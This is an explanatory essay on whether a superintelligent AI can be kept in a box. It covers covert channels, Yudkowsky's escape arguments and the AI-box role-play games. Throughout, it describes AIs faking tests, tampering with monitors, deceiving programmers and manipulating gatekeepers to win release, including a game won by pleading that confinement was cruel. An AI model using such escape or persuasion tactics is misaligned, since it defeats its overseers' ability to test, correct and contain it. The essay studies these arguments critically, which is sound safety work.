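# Can an AI Be Kept in a Box? Yudkowsky's Arguments and the Attempts to Make Them Rigorous

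## What does it mean to keep an AI in a box?

An AI box is an arrangement of hardware, software and rules meant to limit an AI's effects on the world to a few chosen channels. In the version most often debated, the AI runs on a sealed computer with no network connection and can only exchange text with a person at a terminal. That person, the gatekeeper, can also release it, perhaps just by plugging in a cable. The AI's makers would question it, study it, perhaps have it work on problems they cannot solve, and release it only once they judged it safe. Some writers say "containment" or "confinement" instead of "boxing"; *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three terms as synonyms.

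The physical part of the box can be elaborate. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, imagines a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves) containing inert gas or a vacuum, surrounded by high explosives that a gatekeeper can set off, with a concrete bunker over everything. He trusts crude barriers more than clever ones, because an AI without limbs cannot break down a wall but might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock using a blinking light.

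People propose such boxes because the makers of a very capable AI may be unable to tell whether it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what they intend. Misalignment in a weak system is a nuisance, but people fear it in a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task, because such a mind would also be far better at achieving its goals. Babcock and colleagues add that the makers could not rely on tests alone. According to a prominent theory, almost any goal gives an advanced AI reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, so an unsafe AI would have a motive to fake its test results, hide copies of itself in other devices and tamper with whatever is monitoring it. The barriers are meant to make the test results trustworthy, so Babcock and colleagues regard containment as a temporary tool, useful while researchers develop an AI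 that needs no container.

Armstrong offers another reason, which is that a safe boxed AI would be much easier to build than a safe free-roaming one. Libertarians, communists and Kantians would each want a free-roaming AI to share their own values, and nobody knows how to write any of those values down in full. But they could all agree that a safe boxed AI stays in the box and answers questions accurately. The comparison seems right, but it may make a safe boxed AI sound easier to build than it is. Armstrong himself says that to program such rules directly, someone would have to give the AI a correct understanding of space, time, its own location and the consequences of its actions.

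The AI's release depends on a judgement that it is safe. One of Armstrong's suggestions is to ask only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then pick perhaps a thousand of the answers at random and check them exhaustively. The sample has to be picked after the AI has answered, since an AI that could guess which questions were tests might behave well on those alone. This method gives a decent estimate of how often the AI gives bad answers, but it is much weaker against an AI that needs to lie only once. If one answer in a million is the lie that matters, a random sample of a thousand will miss it 999 times out of 1,000.

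### The idea before 2001

Computer security researchers studied a version of this problem long before any AI was capable enough to need a box. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from reading any other files, but it is harder to stop it from passing the data it was given to the program's owner. Lampson named this the confinement problem.

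Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as the program writing the data to a file that the program's owner can read, or sending the owner a message. Less obviously, the program might encode the data in the bill for its services, or use the machine more heavily at some moments than at others so that a second program running alongside could read a message from the slowdowns. A channel is any path, intended or not, by which information passes between a program and the world. Lampson called the channels that nobody designed for communication "covert channels".

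One of his examples, which came from A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, shows that a program can send information even if it only has permission to read files. Suppose the system does not allow one program to read a file while another is writing to it. The first program holds a file open to mean 1 and leaves it closed to mean 0. Its accomplice tries to open the same file for writing, and gets an error if the file is already open. Each attempt conveys one bit, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. A second file signals that a bit is ready, a third signals that the accomplice has received it, and the two programs can repeat the cycle indefinitely. Every additional bit doubles the number of possible messages, so ten bits can distinguish 1,024 messages and twenty bits can distinguish about a million.

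Lampson found that forbidding a program to call any other program guarantees its confinement. He called this rule quite impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. The realistic alternative is to find every channel and block it, or at least limit how much it can carry. He thought this feasible, but he doubted that there was any rigorous way to find all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. Later researchers formally defined what a leak-free system would be.

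Some of Lampson's set-up doesn't carry over to AI. His program has an accomplice outside who knows the code and is waiting for the message. A boxed AI may have no accomplice, and then a flickering signal achieves nothing until someone or something outside responds to it. Lampson also set aside the danger that the program might give wrong results, partly because a cheated customer would have the bad output as evidence. But a person who asks a superintelligence a question beyond human ability may never find out that the answer was bad.

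*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) discusses the idea of confining a machine smarter than its keepers. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attributes it to the engineer Eric Drexler, who in Vinge's account held that rules or physical confinement would let people examine the results of superhuman machines and use them safely. The sealed container that Drexler describes in detail in *Engines Of Creation* (1986) is for molecular machines, some of them able to copy themselves, rather than for an AI. It is a thumb-sized laboratory with layers of sensors, a diamond shell and a charge that incinerates the contents if anything breaches the wall. Such machines are easier to contain because they are so small. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* compares a centimetre of wall around a micron-sized device to kilometres of wall around a human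 being.

Drexler's laboratory has the outline of an AI box, including a public review of each design before anyone builds it outside. But he designed it to let information out and keep objects in, which makes sense when the danger is an object. With a superintelligence inside, much of what people fear is the information. Drexler also thought that walls could stop small replicators, but that no fixed wall would withstand organised malice on a large scale.

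Vinge thought that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". In his thought experiment, you are shut up in your house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, so one minute for them is nearly two years for you. Over some years of your time, Vinge wrote, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Your only advantage in this example is speed, but Vinge expected a real superintelligence to differ from a human in other ways too. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. He was also skeptical of building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted competitors, which people would then build.

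The house story is persuasive, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, that the masters act on the advice, and that the link carries enough words for the advice to free the prisoner. Someone who doubted any of these assumptions could accept everything Vinge says about speed and still think that a box might contain an AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. From 2001 on, he argued that confining what he then called a "transhuman AI" to a sealed computer with only a text channel would not make it safe. He supported this argument with games in which he played the role of the AI.

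### Four questions in one word

When people disagree about whether a box can "contain" an AI, they are often disagreeing about different things. The word runs together four questions:

1. Can the AI get out through people?
2. Can it get out through the machine?
3. Can it do harm through its permitted answers, without getting out at all?
4. Does it want to get out in the first place?

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. A flawless computer won't contain an AI if the gatekeeper lets it out, and an AI with no interest in leaving might still provide the design for a drug that kills people.

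A boxed AI could escape by manipulating the people who guard it, a method security specialists call social engineering. Armstrong considers this the AI's most dangerous tool. He pictures the AI as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. A gatekeeper's good character is no protection, he argues, because the AI can offer a kind gatekeeper a world without poverty or disease. He also thinks most readers who imagine themselves in the AI's place can come up with three or four plausible ways out. This is suggestive, but a plan that seems plausible to its inventor may still fail against a gatekeeper who has decided to say no. How much persuasive power comes with intelligence is an empirical question that intuition does little to settle.

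Engineers are more familiar with securing the machine than the gatekeeper. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software vulnerabilities for flaws in the common products that isolate one program from the rest of a computer. Humans had found a critical flaw in every major product they looked at within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. Disconnecting the computer from the internet helps, but it does not stop the AI from corrupting the tests, disabling the monitors or altering the hardware it runs on. A stranger proposal is that the AI could use ordinary components as an improvised radio transmitter. Still, because people designed the computer, it is at least possible to prove theorems about its design, which nobody can do for a gatekeeper.

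Harm through the permitted answers matters most for an oracle, an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. It could supply plans for a brilliant technology with an undetectable flaw or, as Armstrong notes, become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. One response is to limit how much information each answer can carry. If the oracle may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each reply carries at most about 1.6 bits, while a probability to three figures carries roughly ten and a page of prose can carry thousands. Short replies leave much less room for persuasion, but the oracle can still falsely answer "yes" when asked whether a reactor is safe, which takes only one bit.

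A more ambitious response would be to examine the program before running it and work out whether it will ever do harm. To study whether this is possible, theorists model the AI as a Turing machine, an idealised program with a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape. The endless tape means that, unlike a real computer, it never runs out of memory. Given enough time, a Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can, so theorists can prove things about programs in general without knowing how anyone will build the AI.

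How hard it is to keep an AI in a box also depends on what the AI wants. Here, an AI "wants" a result if it tends to choose whatever actions lead to it, whether or not it has feelings. Many AI systems acquire such tendencies from reward, a number that scores what the system does and that training pushes it to increase. A capable system has a reason to get out if a larger score is available outside the box, or if someone outside could switch it off and end the scoring. If nothing outside can affect the score, it may have no such reason, and the walls need to withstand far less. Armstrong expected more from further work on motives than from further work on walls, which he thought people already knew fairly well how to build. He also thought that rewarding an AI for safe behavior is much easier than specifying exactly what it should value, but makes it much harder to check after training what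 the AI has actually learned to pursue.

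## Why did Yudkowsky think a sealed AI would get out?

Yudkowsky made his case against boxing in pieces over almost thirty years, in mailing-list posts, a book-length design document, a parable and short online articles. Put together, the pieces come to five premises:

1. Humans are not secure systems, so the gatekeeper is one of the things an AI can attack.
2. A gatekeeper who cannot imagine a persuasive argument for opening the box has learned only that their own search found none.
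3. A mind that reasons much faster and better than people do will learn more from a little data than people expect.
4. A physical machine has channels that its builders did not list.
5. If the AI is misaligned, one failure of the box is enough.

Anyone defending the box has to keep the AI from escaping through the gatekeeper or the hardware, or else show that an escape would do only limited damage.

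### The gatekeeper

In a mailing-list discussion at the end of 1996, one participant suggested that valid reasoning would protect the gatekeeper, because a robot that can show by sound argument that it is safe really is safe. Anyone who opened the cage because of an emotional appeal, the participant added, would deserve the result. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Re: Goal-based AI* that humans, himself included, are easy to fool. He argued that a malevolent superintelligence would build an internal model of a human instead of reasoning with its keeper. It would test sequences of statements on the model and use one that led the model to open the box. He asked his readers to imagine "a billion little simulations of yourself" being used to find the right words.

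The same message contains another argument, which may be stronger because it doesn't require the AI to be irresistible. Yudkowsky thought that an honest superintelligence that tried to inform its gatekeepers as fully as possible would probably stay locked up forever, while a dishonest one would say whatever would get it released. If half of all boxed AIs are honest, and an honest one persuades its gatekeeper one time in ten while a dishonest one succeeds nine times in ten, then nine out of ten released AIs are dishonest. A gatekeeper who feels convinced should therefore become less confident that the AI is safe.

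Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, made the case in a short dialogue. One speaker proposes keeping the AI on sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers. The other replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than humans, but that a transhuman AI would talk its way out however strong the box was, because "Humans are not secure." When the first speaker insists that it is always possible to say no, the second answers that the AI would make its keeper want to say yes. If the AI can do that, deciding in advance to refuse does not help much. The dialogue ends with an offer to settle the matter by role-play. Yudkowsky had already played two such games when he posted it.

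Yudkowsky's confidence that an AI would get out clearly depended on how much smarter it was than the person guarding it. In *Re: purpose of AIs*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined facing an AI with sixteen times a human's processing power, four times as smart as himself, on an isolated computer that could only print text. He would start out determined not to release it, watch his own mind for anything peculiar, and smash the machine if he noticed a change. The AI would have to alter his thinking in steps too small to notice, until he no longer wanted to destroy it. He wrote that this "might be a fair fight", though he expected to lose eventually if he kept talking without smashing the machine. Against a vastly greater mind, he thought he would have no chance. Nobody has a unit in which one mind is four times as smart as another, so the numbers are not literal measurements.

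All of this assumes one person alone at a terminal. In the forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, a commenter called Arenamontanus brought up real prisoners. Presumably many of them argue for their release, yet very few get out that way, because prisons have rules, checks on decisions and penalties for disloyal jailers. Suppose that five people must all agree before the box opens, and that the AI has a one in ten chance of persuading each of them. If those chances were independent, it would succeed once in 100,000 tries. They would not be, because all five would read the same words and share the same human weaknesses, but persuading five people would still be harder than persuading one. Prisoners are also about as clever as their jailers, so they are a poor guide to a superintelligence, and Arenamontanus left open whether such a system would hold one.

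Another gap in the first premise is that even if some sequence of words would make a given person open the box, the AI may not be able to find it. The billion simulations are useful only if they resemble the person at the terminal, and a sealed AI might know that person only from a few pages of typing. Colin Hales, a list member, made a related point in 2002. He argued that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been boxed in the first place. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, mostly agreed, but added that some people would still propose training the AI with exposure to the outside world and boxing it afterwards. Such an AI would know a great deal about people before its first conversation with a gatekeeper.

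### An argument nobody can think of

The first speaker in the 2002 dialogue also says, of the words that might change the decision, "I can't imagine anything". The speaker looked for an argument that would work and did not find one. Whether that counts as evidence depends on whether the speaker would have found such an argument if it existed. A locksmith who examines a lock and sees no way to pick it has learned something, because locksmiths often find a way when there is one. A gatekeeper who tries to foresee the best argument of a much greater mind is like someone who has never picked a lock, who learns almost nothing from examining it because they would see no way to pick it whether or not there was one.

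So the premise removes a bad reason for trusting the box, but it gives no reason to think that a winning argument exists. Nobody can imagine a sentence that would turn a reader's hair blue, but that doesn't make it likely that there is one. Yudkowsky's claim also needs some reason to think that human minds have undiscovered weaknesses that an AI could exploit. Fraud and propaganda offer a little support, since they sometimes lead people to do what they once swore they never would. But those were the work of humans, and Yudkowsky's claim is about how much further a better mind could go. He gave his fullest picture of that in a story.

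### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. One day, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, at a rate of about one star per second. The stars are at very different distances from Earth, yet the light from each change arrives on schedule. Each change can be read as a binary digit, so humanity is receiving about one bit per second.

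The code is highly redundant. It falls into groups of 32 bits, each consisting of four 8-bit numbers, and after 16,384 bits, or about four and a half hours, it starts approximately repeating itself. That suggests a grid with 512 groups in each row. When the flickering stops, after about a month and a half, Earth has received 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256). This is half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo.

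Almost all the brainpower on the planet goes into studying the grid. To guard against theories that fit the data only in hindsight, researchers occasionally show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the sequence and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. After years, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule.

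Ten years after the first grid, a second one begins to arrive. Its first 128 bits look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict, but they fit small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space. The third grid, another ten years later, shows how the movement is changing, and physicists have to make a major revision. The fourth adds little. The fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as everyone expects.

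The grids are successive frames of a video. Over the following millennia, humans make out creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that the aliens are not very bright, and that the human universe is a simulation running on an alien computer. They infer what they can about the aliens' psychology by guessing how they evolved, and they take care to seem stupid. A million years go by before the aliens explain how to signal back.

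After that, the humans persuade the aliens to give them Internet access, break into computers on the alien network and read a handful of physics papers. Over about a century they solve the aliens' equivalent of the protein-folding problem. They send orders to laboratories and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything.

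The humans in the story are in the position of a boxed AI, and the aliens are its keepers. Vinge's prisoner in the locked house had a million-fold speed advantage. Half a billion years in three days is an advantage of about sixty billion, which shouldn't be read as a forecast. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk written mainly by Rob Bensinger and reviewed by Yudkowsky, gives a much lower minimum for a superintelligence: a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. At that rate, three days would give the prisoners about 82 years, which is still plenty of time to plan a conversation.

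### How much can a little data tell?

Yudkowsky wrote *That Alien Message* in response to people who say that there is a limit to how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agreed that there is a limit, because a new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But four million bits could in principle identify one hypothesis among equally likely ones, even if their number had more than a million digits. The limit is lower for a repetitive message, which carries no more information than its compressed version, but Yudkowsky thought it was still far above anything the humans in his story achieve. He compared it to the power of a supernova, which is also limited but far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect against.

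The ideal he had in mind is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It gives each one a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of program length, then adjusts the weights as data comes in. A law of physics that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts with a weight of about 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>, so it needs about 1,000 bits of evidence in its favour to become plausible. If the true laws are short, as Yudkowsky believed, half a megabyte of the right data would be more than enough to find them. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because it takes infinite computing power. Yudkowsky said he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to using its data that efficiently.

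Even a superintelligence would need the right kind of data, because an observation favours one theory over another only if the two predict different things. If both predict the same image, seeing it doesn't change their relative odds, however clever the observer is. In his boldest example, Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would already be considering general relativity after three frames. Those frames span about a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple starting from rest falls roughly two centimetres. Einstein's and Newton's predictions for that fall differ by something like one part in a billion, while a webcam might measure it to one part in a hundred.

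Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider Einstein's theory after seeing the video frames, not that it would think the theory most likely. This is plausible if the AI generates theories in order of simplicity. But an escape plan that depends on physics requires knowing which theory is correct.

The story supports this objection. After years of work, Earth's best minds are left with two theories, and they need about two minutes of new data to choose between them. Later, the humans learn much of what they need from the aliens' physics papers. They learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did, but someone still had to run those experiments. A box that kept out the papers would have been harder to escape, although keeping them out achieves nothing if the AI studied them during training.

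Experiments also take time, however fast the AI thinks. MIRI concedes that a civilisation thinking at ten thousand times our speed would not necessarily develop technology ten thousand times faster, just as a car that was a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. But a fast thinker could plan each experiment as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and run simulations first, so that it needed few real tests. This seems right, but a simulation cannot supply a fact about the world that nobody has measured, and a sealed AI has no laboratory in which to measure it.

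A sealed AI can still learn from its gatekeeper, because each message it sends is a small experiment and the reply is data about that person. The premise about learning from little data is therefore most doubtful where the AI needs new physics, and more plausible where it needs only psychology. Even then, the AI has to wait for a human to read and type, so its speed gives it more time to plan each message but not more replies.

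### Strategies people cannot foresee

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) called an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. The usual cause is superior intelligence. For example, anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did by making those moves. A less competent AI can also be uncontainable if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to think about.

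What an agent can do depends as much on the domain as on the agent. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for people to master completely, so even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. A chess novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but can be sure it will not knock the board over.

In the strong form, people would fail to recognise the strategy even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is an eleventh-century householder who wants to keep cool. This person would understand running river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because seeing why it works requires facts that nobody yet knew. Similarly, a gatekeeper might read an AI's whole plan, find nothing wrong with it, and approve it. This is a serious problem for any box that relies on people reviewing what comes out. But the example assumes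 that the AI already has the extra facts, and humanity needed centuries of experiments to learn the ones behind the air conditioner.

### Channels nobody listed

An AI playing tic-tac-toe can be contained only as long as its options are limited to the nine squares. Yudkowsky noted that the AI might switch its transistors in a pattern that turned them into a radio, escape onto the Internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. In retrospect, its options would then have included actions that affected the real world. Every game and every computer is part of that world, which is far more complicated than the game.

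Yudkowsky called such complicated domains "rich", and he held that almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all anyone knows. Even a real game of chess offers options that are not moves on the board. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, switch the pieces while they look away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. To make the claim less vague, he restated it as a probability. He said people should assign at least a 1/3 chance that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable whenever its options are more complicated than those of a machine that only reports whether statements are provable from the standard axioms of set theory.

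Yudkowsky's figure of one in three is low for a claim that starts with "almost all", and he did not derive it from anything. It makes more sense as a rule of caution, since few people would cross a bridge if there were a one-in-three chance of it facing a load its engineers never considered.

Given Lampson's covert channels, any real machine probably has some that its builders missed. But a channel is useful to the AI only if the AI can control it. Yudkowsky's example of a useless connection is a pebble on Earth, whose gravity pulls very slightly on the Moon. Throwing the pebble affects the Moon, but presumably not in any way that an AI could single out and use.

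Physical barriers also have an advantage over human gatekeepers. A metal cage that weakens radio waves by a known factor does so however intelligent the AI sending them is. But the builders may not have thought of everything the cage doesn't stop.

### Why surprise does not settle the outcome

Cognitive uncontainability does not yet have a formal definition. Suppose we call an agent containable when people can foresee every strategy it might use. We would have to specify who the people are, how long they may think, whether they may use computers, and what counts as one strategy. If strategies that differ by a single keystroke count as different, almost any complicated program is uncontainable, but if "persuade someone to open the door" counts as one strategy, people have already foreseen most strategies. We would also have to define the boundary of the domain, which Yudkowsky's radio example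 suggests is very hard.

The strong form also needs a way to compare how likely a strategy looks to succeed, given what people know, with how likely it really is to succeed. None of this would measure danger, since an AI that did nothing but write very surprising poems might well count as uncontainable.

Even a perfect definition would not show that the AI gets out. A novice who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still safely predict that Deep Blue will win. The outcome can be predictable even when the moves are not, but a predictable outcome can equally favour the machine's opponent. No chess player, however brilliant, can checkmate a lone king with only a king and a bishop, because the rules allow no such position. The defender can know this without foreseeing any moves.

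The makers of a box would like to show that nothing the AI might try would work, because then they would not need to know what it was going to try. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against a box that blocks only the attacks its makers thought of, and much weaker against one with a limit that holds for every attack. However, any proof of such a limit applies to a model of the box, which may leave out the physics that lets a circuit act as a radio and usually leaves out the human gatekeeper.

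### Why one failure would be enough

In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky argued that an AI does not have to hate people to hurt them. His example was a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such an AI would gather resources, deceive its programmers, and give no sign that its values differed from theirs until it was nearly certain of success.

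If this is right, a long record of good behaviour inside the box is only weak evidence that an AI is safe, because a patient misaligned AI could produce the same record. MIRI compares such tests to giving somebody power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power.

MIRI also notes that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of working, have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. But attempts from inside a box are risky, since the keepers may switch the AI off if they notice one. A careful AI would therefore make few attempts, perhaps only one, and would wait until the odds were very good. Yudkowsky described this kind of AI to Caplan, and its keepers would have fewer warnings to learn from.

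One escape is enough only if the AI can then do irreversible harm. An AI of roughly human ability might not manage that, and if its keepers caught it, they could build a better box. Yudkowsky had a far more powerful AI in mind. In 2001 he thought the most likely scenario was an extremely fast rise to superintelligence, followed by control of advanced nanotechnology. Someone who expects slower progress can accept his other premises and still hope to learn from some early escapes.

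### How his view changed

In the 1999 message about the isolated computer, Yudkowsky added that in real life he would let the AI out immediately, because he was its friend. He thought this was correct, and that anyone who did not smash the machine would probably come to agree.

Within two years he was writing about escape as a catastrophe. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked readers to accept for the moment that a transhuman AI without benevolent goals "probably counts as a total loss for humanity", even in a locked basement with no Internet access and only a text terminal. He already had a low opinion of boxes when he sided with the AI, so that opinion did not originally come from fear of what was inside them.

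The 2001 document mostly treats the weakness of boxes as a design assumption. Yudkowsky argued that designers should plan as if nobody could constrain an AI by force, just as the engineers of a toll bridge plan for ten times the expected traffic. He thought adding layers of safeguards was the wrong focus: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He did recommend some safeguards, including a counter for self-improving systems. If a system that normally made 1,000 improvements a day suddenly made 50,000, the counter would page the programmers, save the system's state and shut the system down. He called this makeshift, and expected safeguards on a more mature AI to work only if the AI agreed with the reasons for them.

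An assumption made for safety is easier to defend than a prediction, which needs evidence. Engineers can plan for ten times the traffic without believing it will come. But by the 2002 dialogue, the speaker on Yudkowsky's side was predicting that a transhuman AI would persuade its keeper to let it out.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, puts more emphasis on the shortage of second chances. He argued that people would have to succeed on the "first critical try", though he did not claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. One purpose of a box is to provide retries. While the box holds, developers can test an AI, find a fault and start again. If Yudkowsky is right about gatekeepers and hidden channels, the box stops providing retries once the AI is capable enough for its faults to be deadly.

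By 2025 the emphasis had moved again, to the objection that a sealed AI would be useless. MIRI accepts that someone could, in theory, keep a misaligned superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no network connection or human contact. But companies build AI to change the world, so they give it the access it needs to do that. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title makes no exception for a sealed AI.

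The argument about usefulness is easier to accept than the argument from 2002 because it does not require the AI to be a brilliant persuader, but it also proves less. A box could fall between a buried computer, which lets out nothing, and an AI on the open Internet, which can send out almost anything. It could let out only one checked proof, or a single yes or no, and the burial example does not show whether such a box could be both safe and worth building.

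## What happened in the AI-box experiments, and what do they show?

At the end of the 2002 dialogue, Yudkowsky offered a bet. He would play the boxed AI, another person would play the gatekeeper, and they would type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not let the AI out, Yudkowsky would pay $10. He said the point of the game was to prove wrong the people who could not imagine an AI persuading them against their will.

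### Yudkowsky's five games

Nathan Russell was the first gatekeeper, in March 2002, and he let the AI out. David McFadzean knew about that game and was still sure that no words would work on him. He played in July 2002 and let the AI out too. McFadzean kept talking after the two-hour minimum, and Yudkowsky thought the game took around four hours. Yudkowsky would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 for refusing to let the AI out, and neither gatekeeper had any money at risk.

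Yudkowsky later played three more games for far higher stakes. This time, the other players offered to pay him thousands of dollars, $5,000 for example, if he could talk them into opening the box. He first made sure they could afford to lose the money. He won the first of these games, lost the next two, and then stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

Yudkowsky also thought that these later opponents were mostly curious, and did not sincerely believe they could hold out against a transhuman AI. The one who let him out wrote afterwards that they had tried to be indifferent to the money because they wanted to see his methods. This opponent doubted that he could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

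### The rules

Russell and McFadzean agreed to only two rules, secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second game, as a guide for future players. He said he had voluntarily followed its rules for the AI player in both games.

| Rule | Whom it helps |
|---|---|
| The gatekeeper must stay and talk for the agreed minimum time. | The AI player. A real gatekeeper could walk away. |
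| The AI player cannot lose before time is up, and can play on for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking. | The AI player. The gatekeeper cannot threaten to destroy the machine at the first mention of freedom. |
| One gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI, and cannot consult real friends or a committee. | The AI player, who has only one person to persuade. |
| The AI player decides the result of any test of the AI, and can supply the story of how its makers built it. | The AI player. |
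| The AI player may lie, and may ignore the usual ethics of persuasion. | The AI player. |
| The AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. | The gatekeeper. |
| The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. | The gatekeeper. Typing "You are out" by mistake does not count, and neither does accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. |
| The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. | The gatekeeper, enormously. |
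| The gatekeeper has the final say in any dispute about the rules. | The gatekeeper. |
| Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both consent. | Probably the AI player, who can try tactics that would be embarrassing in public. |

The rule about test results lets the AI player settle what is true in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can type "here's a cure for cancer", and both players must treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. Timwi, in *about the ai box experiment*, complained that the rules already gave the AI player a way to win within seconds. But a gatekeeper can accept that the AI has cured cancer and still refuse to release it.

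In theory, the gatekeeper's right to refuse for no reason outweighs everything that helps the AI player, because a gatekeeper willing to type "no" for two hours cannot lose. Many people were therefore surprised by Yudkowsky's wins, and some suspected that he had cheated. He never intended the game to be balanced, and he contrasted it with ordinary role-playing, where both sides want a fair chance. If the AI player had turned out to have no chance, he would have accepted that as a valid answer to the question.

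Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he expected people to read them and say, "I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He argued that people who didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives its user full control of a computer). The only hint he has given about his method is that he used no clever trick and did it the hard way.

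### Games by other people

Other people have since played the AI and won, though it is hard to say how often. Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* reports that Justin Corwin got out many times, but not every time.

Tuxedage was a user of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. In September 2013 he reported, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, that he had won one game as the gatekeeper and another as the AI. He had lost as the AI in January. He played the second game under stricter rules of his own. Yudkowsky's protocol allowed a gatekeeper to type "k" after every message without reading it, or to look at Facebook during the game, so Tuxedage banned both. A reader checked the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

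After thinking it over, SoundLogic, Tuxedage's gatekeeper in that game, no longer stood by the decision and compared it to going through a phase of wanting to let the AI out. A real AI could escape during one such phase.

In the same post, Tuxedage claims that winning as the AI is "ridiculously easy" but also advises that gatekeepers should win by default, with any exception a statistical anomaly. His next two games fit the advice better. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, he described losing both, against gatekeepers who had each agreed to pay $300 to play, or $750 if he won. He had put his chances of winning at 90 per cent in one game and 85 per cent in the other, while the gatekeepers had put them at 2 per cent and under 1 per cent. If his estimates had been right, his chance of losing both games would have been only 1.5 per cent.

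One of the two gatekeepers, Alexei, had worried that the AI player could invent a backstory that left him no good reason to refuse. He persuaded Tuxedage to let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the imaginary world. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day it stayed in the box, Alexei could reply that in this world nobody died. The other gatekeeper, who was anonymous, had read Tuxedage's earlier posts about his methods and used deception to disrupt his script. That game lasted five hours and ran to 17,000 words.

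Both gatekeepers said they had come close to losing. After winning his game, Alexei concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument had been a terrible way to estimate his chance of being persuaded. This is Yudkowsky's second premise. But Tuxedage wondered whether people who had paid $300 to play him were convincing themselves that they had been impressed.

The most informative game is one that the AI won and whose log anyone can read. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) describes playing the AI from inside a closet lined with pillows, fully expecting to lose. The gatekeeper, a regular role-playing partner called Tarwedge, put the AI's chance of winning at 0 per cent. He planned to use up the time by asking so many questions that the AI would never get to its own arguments.

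The AI eventually won its release by pleading that its confinement was cruel. It said that having almost no contact with the world was like sensory deprivation and was wearing it down. Then it seemed to realise that its makers could restore it from a backup whenever it broke down, and might already have done so many times. It begged Tarwedge to say that this was the first time. He refused, but he had run out of reasons to keep it locked up, and he released it after two hours and 32 minutes.

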